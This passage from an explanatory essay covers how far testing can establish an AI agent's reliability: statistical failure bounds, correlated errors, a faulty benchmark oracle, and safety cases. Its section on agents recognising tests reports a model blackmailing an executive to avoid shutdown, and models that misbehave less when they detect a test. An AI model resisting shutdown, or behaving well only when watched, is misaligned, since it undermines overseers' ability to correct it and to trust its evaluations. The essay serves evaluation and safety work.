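Some software has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

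Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems, because testers can feed in inputs much faster than they arrive in use. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to 1.32 years. With one input a month, it would fall to 16 days. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that the tester must also check every answer. Both warnings apply to agents. A small shop's agent may get only a few dozen refund requests a day, but a test with a real model can take minutes and may need a person or another model to judge the reply.

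Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working if it has already run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no earlier opinion of the program, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program therefore has a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000.

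An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier reason. In one example, the observer wants to test for 1,000 hours and then claim that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The observer would need to hold nearly that belief before the test began.

A good record with earlier products rarely justifies so much trust. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For a team whose last five agents all turned out well, this is 86%.

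According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way.

A rare fault matters if many people use the software, even though few agents need to be as reliable as an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. If 100,000 copies of a coding agent ran continuously, one such fault would cause an error about every 18 days.

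### Estimating what the tests have not reached

A clean series also contains some information about behaviour that has not appeared yet. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), Marcel Böhme adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. The tester sorts the runs into kinds, for example by the set of branches that each run takes through the harness. If *f*₁ kinds appeared exactly once in *n* runs, the probability that the next run will show a new kind is approximately

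*f*₁ ÷ *n*.

Suppose the shop's developer has 30,000 clean runs, and 60 kinds of behaviour appeared in only one run each. The chance that the next run does something new is then about 1 in 500. New behaviour isn't necessarily faulty, so the failure rate could still be below 1 in 10,000. But the generator is still reaching new paths through the program, and stopping now would leave some of them untested.

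The estimate assumes the runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Generators that learn from earlier runs violate this assumption. AgenTest, for instance, favours strategies that have already exposed bugs, so its last runs come from a different distribution than its first. Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that this kind of adaptation biases the estimate for fuzzers.

The estimate also gives an upper limit on the rate of undiscovered failures if the tester sorts runs in a way that would count every failure as a new kind of behaviour. Sorting runs by the branches they take can miss failures. In the chat interface without deduplication, a repeated text fragment takes the same branches as a new one, so the tester would put the faulty run in a familiar group and the estimate would not reflect the failure.

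### When real use differs from the scenarios

All these limits describe the scenarios that the generator produces. To apply them to customers, the developer needs the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations that the agent meets in real use. If a share *w*₁ of real sessions is of one kind and fails at the rate *p*₁, and so on for the other kinds, the overall rate is

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

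Suppose 5% of the shop's customers ask about several orders in one conversation, but only 300 of the 30,000 scenarios do so. If all 300 runs are clean, the failure rate for these conversations could still be as high as 1%. Such failures could therefore affect 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of all sessions, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit that the developer would have claimed from all 30,000 runs. The remedy is to run many more of these scenarios and calculate their limit separately.

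Littlewood and Strigini report that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) gives a recent example with agents, using the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench. One agent sometimes stalled, sending at least five almost empty replies in a row without calling a tool. On the shop tasks, it stalled in 6.5% of runs when the simulated customer wrote in English and 13.2% when the customer wrote in Chinese. On the airline tasks, it stalled in 9.7% of runs in English and 4.3% in Chinese. A developer who had tested only the shop tasks would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stall more often in Chinese on the airline tasks too.

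Recorded sessions from the current version are probably the best guide to the usage profile, though a new feature can change what people ask for. An average over typical use doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who look for one input that works and then use it repeatedly. A fault that affects one session in a million by chance may affect every session an attacker starts.

Kekatos and colleagues found the three tools that avoided their monitor's location check after completing the rest of their evaluation, including the generated suite with no misses. The limit of 1.8% was correct for the seven families of attack in the generator, but an attacker with access to one of the three tools could have bypassed the check every time.

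### Errors that the reference shares

A reference implementation makes a good oracle only if it is right when the software is wrong. Two programs may fail on the same inputs even if they were written independently. If each failed on 0.07% of inputs and their failures were statistically independent, both would fail on only about one input in two million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. As Butler and Finelli recount, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and other researchers later found the same in their own experiments.

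Part of the explanation is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another cause, which applies even if the programmers have nothing in common: some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on 7% of these and on none of the rest. Each program still fails on 0.07% of all inputs. But both now fail on

0.01 × 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.000049

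of them, or about 1 in 20,000. This is a hundred times as often as independence would predict.

A second program can still be very useful. In this example, the reference gives the right answer for 93% of the inputs on which the software fails, so comparing the two programs' answers would reveal at least that share of the failures. It would reveal more if the programs sometimes gave different wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from the experiments that diverse versions are more reliable than single ones, but by much less than independence would imply. Multiplying the two failure rates therefore gives too low an estimate of how often both programs fail.

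Testing cannot easily justify that multiplication either. Butler and Finelli describe a hypothetical case in which programs fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no shared failure, even though the true rate could be a thousand times what independence predicts.

Language models seem to share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

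The figure comes mostly from benchmark questions rather than verdicts on agents, so it doesn't apply directly here. But it weakens the case for treating a judge model from another company as independent. If the agent's model and the judge's model both misinterpret the same sentence of the shop's refund policy, the judge will approve the wrong refund.

### An oracle that read the wrong records

An oracle can also fail because of an ordinary bug. Chen found one while checking results from τ-bench. To decide whether an agent has succeeded, the benchmark computes a hash of the shop's records as the agent left them. It then resets the database, carries out the correct solution and compares a hash of the result with the first one. The verdict is correct, but the benchmark never restores the agent's records.

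This does no harm in the benchmark's own program, which uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness read it again because it scored each run separately after the session ended. By then the database held the correct solution, whatever the agent had done. In Chen's smallest example, the agent changes nothing and says goodbye, and the database check passes.

Chen had collected 4,320 runs with four agents. The model provider offered no way to repeat them exactly, so Chen replayed the recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character, which is strong evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

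The error also distorted the comparison between agents. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest score, at 98.0%, and Qwen3.7-Plus was second. The correction lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 33.6 percentage points, dropping it to third, and lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's by 24.5 points to 73.1%, which put it first. The top two agents were too close to separate both before and after the correction, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from level with the best to clearly behind.

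An oracle fault can greatly weaken a statistical limit. By the corrected count, 1,491 runs failed, but the faulty oracle detected only 247 of them, or about one in six. With such an oracle, the developer would need about 180,000 clean runs instead of 30,000 to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Even 180,000 runs are enough only if the oracle misses failures at random. No number of runs will reveal a kind of failure that the oracle never detects, and this one never detected a wrong change to the database in a session that ended normally.

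Simple checks that don't need a language model would have exposed the fault. A tester can score the same finished run twice and confirm that the verdict and the records stay the same. The tester can also confirm that the oracle fails a run in which the agent does nothing and passes a run with the correct solution.

Chen built eight checks of this sort and tried them on oracles with planted faults from seven classes, such as an oracle that passes everything. They detected the fault in 54 of 57 cases. All three misses involved the same fault, in which the oracle suppresses its own error messages, so the check for errors came back as not applicable. Chen designed both the checks and the faults, so this rate does not predict how many unknown faults the checks would find. An attempt to use the checks on a second benchmark failed because a program outside that benchmark could not reconstruct the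 correct final state.

Planting faults is still the most direct way to find out what an oracle detects, but the result applies only to the faults planted. Xu and Tao's frozen suite caught five of ten mutants. That is not a general detection rate, so 0.5 is not a justified value of *s* for that suite.

### Agents that recognise a test

Simulated users and invented tool results can make a test unlike real use, and a capable model may notice. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By 2026, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as tests in the replay study by Williams and colleagues.

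Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters to the argument only if this changes what the model does. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 played an email agent that learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

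That comparison doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test by altering what a model's written reasoning said about whether it was in a test. Test awareness made covert misbehaviour less frequent, and removing that awareness made it more frequent.

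Researchers disagree about how much it matters that models can recognise tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on scheming (AI systems pursuing hidden goals) for relying too much on anecdotes and attributing human traits to models too readily. A model that can classify a transcript when a researcher asks also may not raise the question by itself in the middle of a task. And many faults don't depend on the model's willingness to behave. An agent that counts 31 days as 30, for example, will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test.

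In the worst case, the agent never misbehaves in a test that it recognises, so only the unrecognised runs provide evidence. GPT-5.2's lowest recognition rate for any group of traditional tests was 98.9%. At that rate, only 330 of 30,000 clean runs would count, and the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. By contrast, GPT-5.2 took at most about 14% of replayed conversations for tests, which would leave about 25,800 useful runs and a limit of 1.2 in 10,000.

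The worst case, in which a system behaves well under test and badly in use, is too pessimistic an assumption for most faults, but it is reasonable to plan for it when testing whether a model would deceive its users or evade its controls. It doesn't arise for a harness tested with scripted replies, because code that masks passwords or checks permissions does the same thing under test as in use, unless a developer has given it a separate test mode.

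### A certificate based on generated scenarios

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes using generated tests to decide formally whether to deploy an agent. The developer first defines an operational envelope, which lists what the agent may do, which subjects it may deal with, which rules it must never break, which regulations apply and how independently it may act. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report, but may not approve a loan, and must never tell a customer that it has reported them.

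A language model generates scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's terms, rules and measures. Each regulation should have at least one scenario in which the agent applies it correctly and one in which the agent has to detect a violation. Another model judges the results. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios receives a certificate, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and one below 80% may not go into production.

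A single pass rate is a weak basis for this decision because it treats all failures alike. An agent could tell one customer in 20 about a secret report and still have a 95% pass rate. It would make more sense to require a clean result on the rules the agent must never break and set a separate limit for ordinary mistakes.

The number of scenarios also limits what a clean result supports. Each suite in Tuan and Sanyal's pilot study had 30 scenarios, and an agent that passed all 30 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 10%. It would take about 60 clean, independent runs to support a failure rate below 5%.

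The pilot also tested how well the generated suites cover the rules and detect faults. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of generating scenarios across finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, using Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information given to the generator | Regulatory requirements covered | Planted faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| types of user and of scenario | 33% | 53% |
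| passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The proposal requires a suite to cover 95% of the applicable rules, and the best method covered about half of that. The structured ontology was significantly better than the method based on types of user and scenario, but not significantly better than the other two methods. It also detected the fewest planted faults, although the differences in fault detection may be due to chance and did not recur with two other generator models. If a suite detects only 40% of the failures that matter, 2.5 times as many clean runs are needed.

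Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge these limits. They call the 95% and 80% thresholds illustrative because nobody has compared them with incident rates after deployment. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. The program that would run the scenarios and block uncertified agents is still a proposed design. Claude Sonnet 4 both generated and judged the main set of scenarios, so its judgments may be biased towards its own output. One person designed both the ontology and the checklist that measured its coverage, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

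Some parts of the proposal are useful even without the pass rate. The certificate applies to one exact combination of code, model and ontology, and lapses when any of them changes. The envelope lists what the agent may do, so a reader can see which uses the tests were meant to cover. Tuan and Sanyal also describe a fault that this kind of testing can find. An agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank can test every later version for that fault.

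### Narrower claims and the safety case

Xu and Tao ask what one can conclude when a set of checks reports no problems. After the repair, their own suite has caught each of the ten faults on the list, which is good support for the modest claim that it would catch those faults. This claim requires no operational profile or assumption about how often the faults occur.

A test supports an even stronger claim when it covers every item on a complete list. After finding the three tools that avoided the location check, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with each tool that can place one, and checks that the tool refuses. All five tools now pass. Because the test covers all of them instead of a sample, the result needs no confidence limit.

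| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests would catch these named faults | the tests fail on a mutant with each fault | faults that nobody has named |
| Every tool that can place a record goes through the location check | a test of each tool | tools missing from the list, and other ways around the check |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios from this generator lead to a failure | 30,000 independent clean runs and an oracle that notices the failures | situations that the generator doesn't produce |
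| The new version does what the old one did in these sessions | matching recordings | faults that both versions share |

A developer can combine such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month and can tolerate $1,000 a month in wrong refunds of about $40 each. That allows 25 wrong refunds a month, or one in 800 requests. If the scenarios match what customers ask for, about 2,400 clean runs would support this limit with a perfect oracle, and about 4,800 with an oracle that detects half the failures.

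The shop doesn't have to rely on that last condition alone. The developer can add code outside the model that refuses a second refund for the same order, refuses any refund above the price paid, and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $2,000. If this code works, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day, even if the model misbehaves in a way no scenario covered. The code is short and deterministic, so the developer can test each rule against named mutants and confirm that every tool that can move money goes through it. The statistical evidence then only has to address losses below the daily limit.

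Littlewood and Strigini observe that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They calculate that a good development record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The shop's daily limit adds more than another source of statistical evidence would, because the limit doesn't depend on how often the model fails.

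The safety case should also state when it stops applying. A new model invalidates the 2,400 runs but not the tests of the refund limit. Adding a tool that issues store credit may hardly change the failure rate if customers rarely use it, but the agent could then give away money in a way the daily limit doesn't cover.
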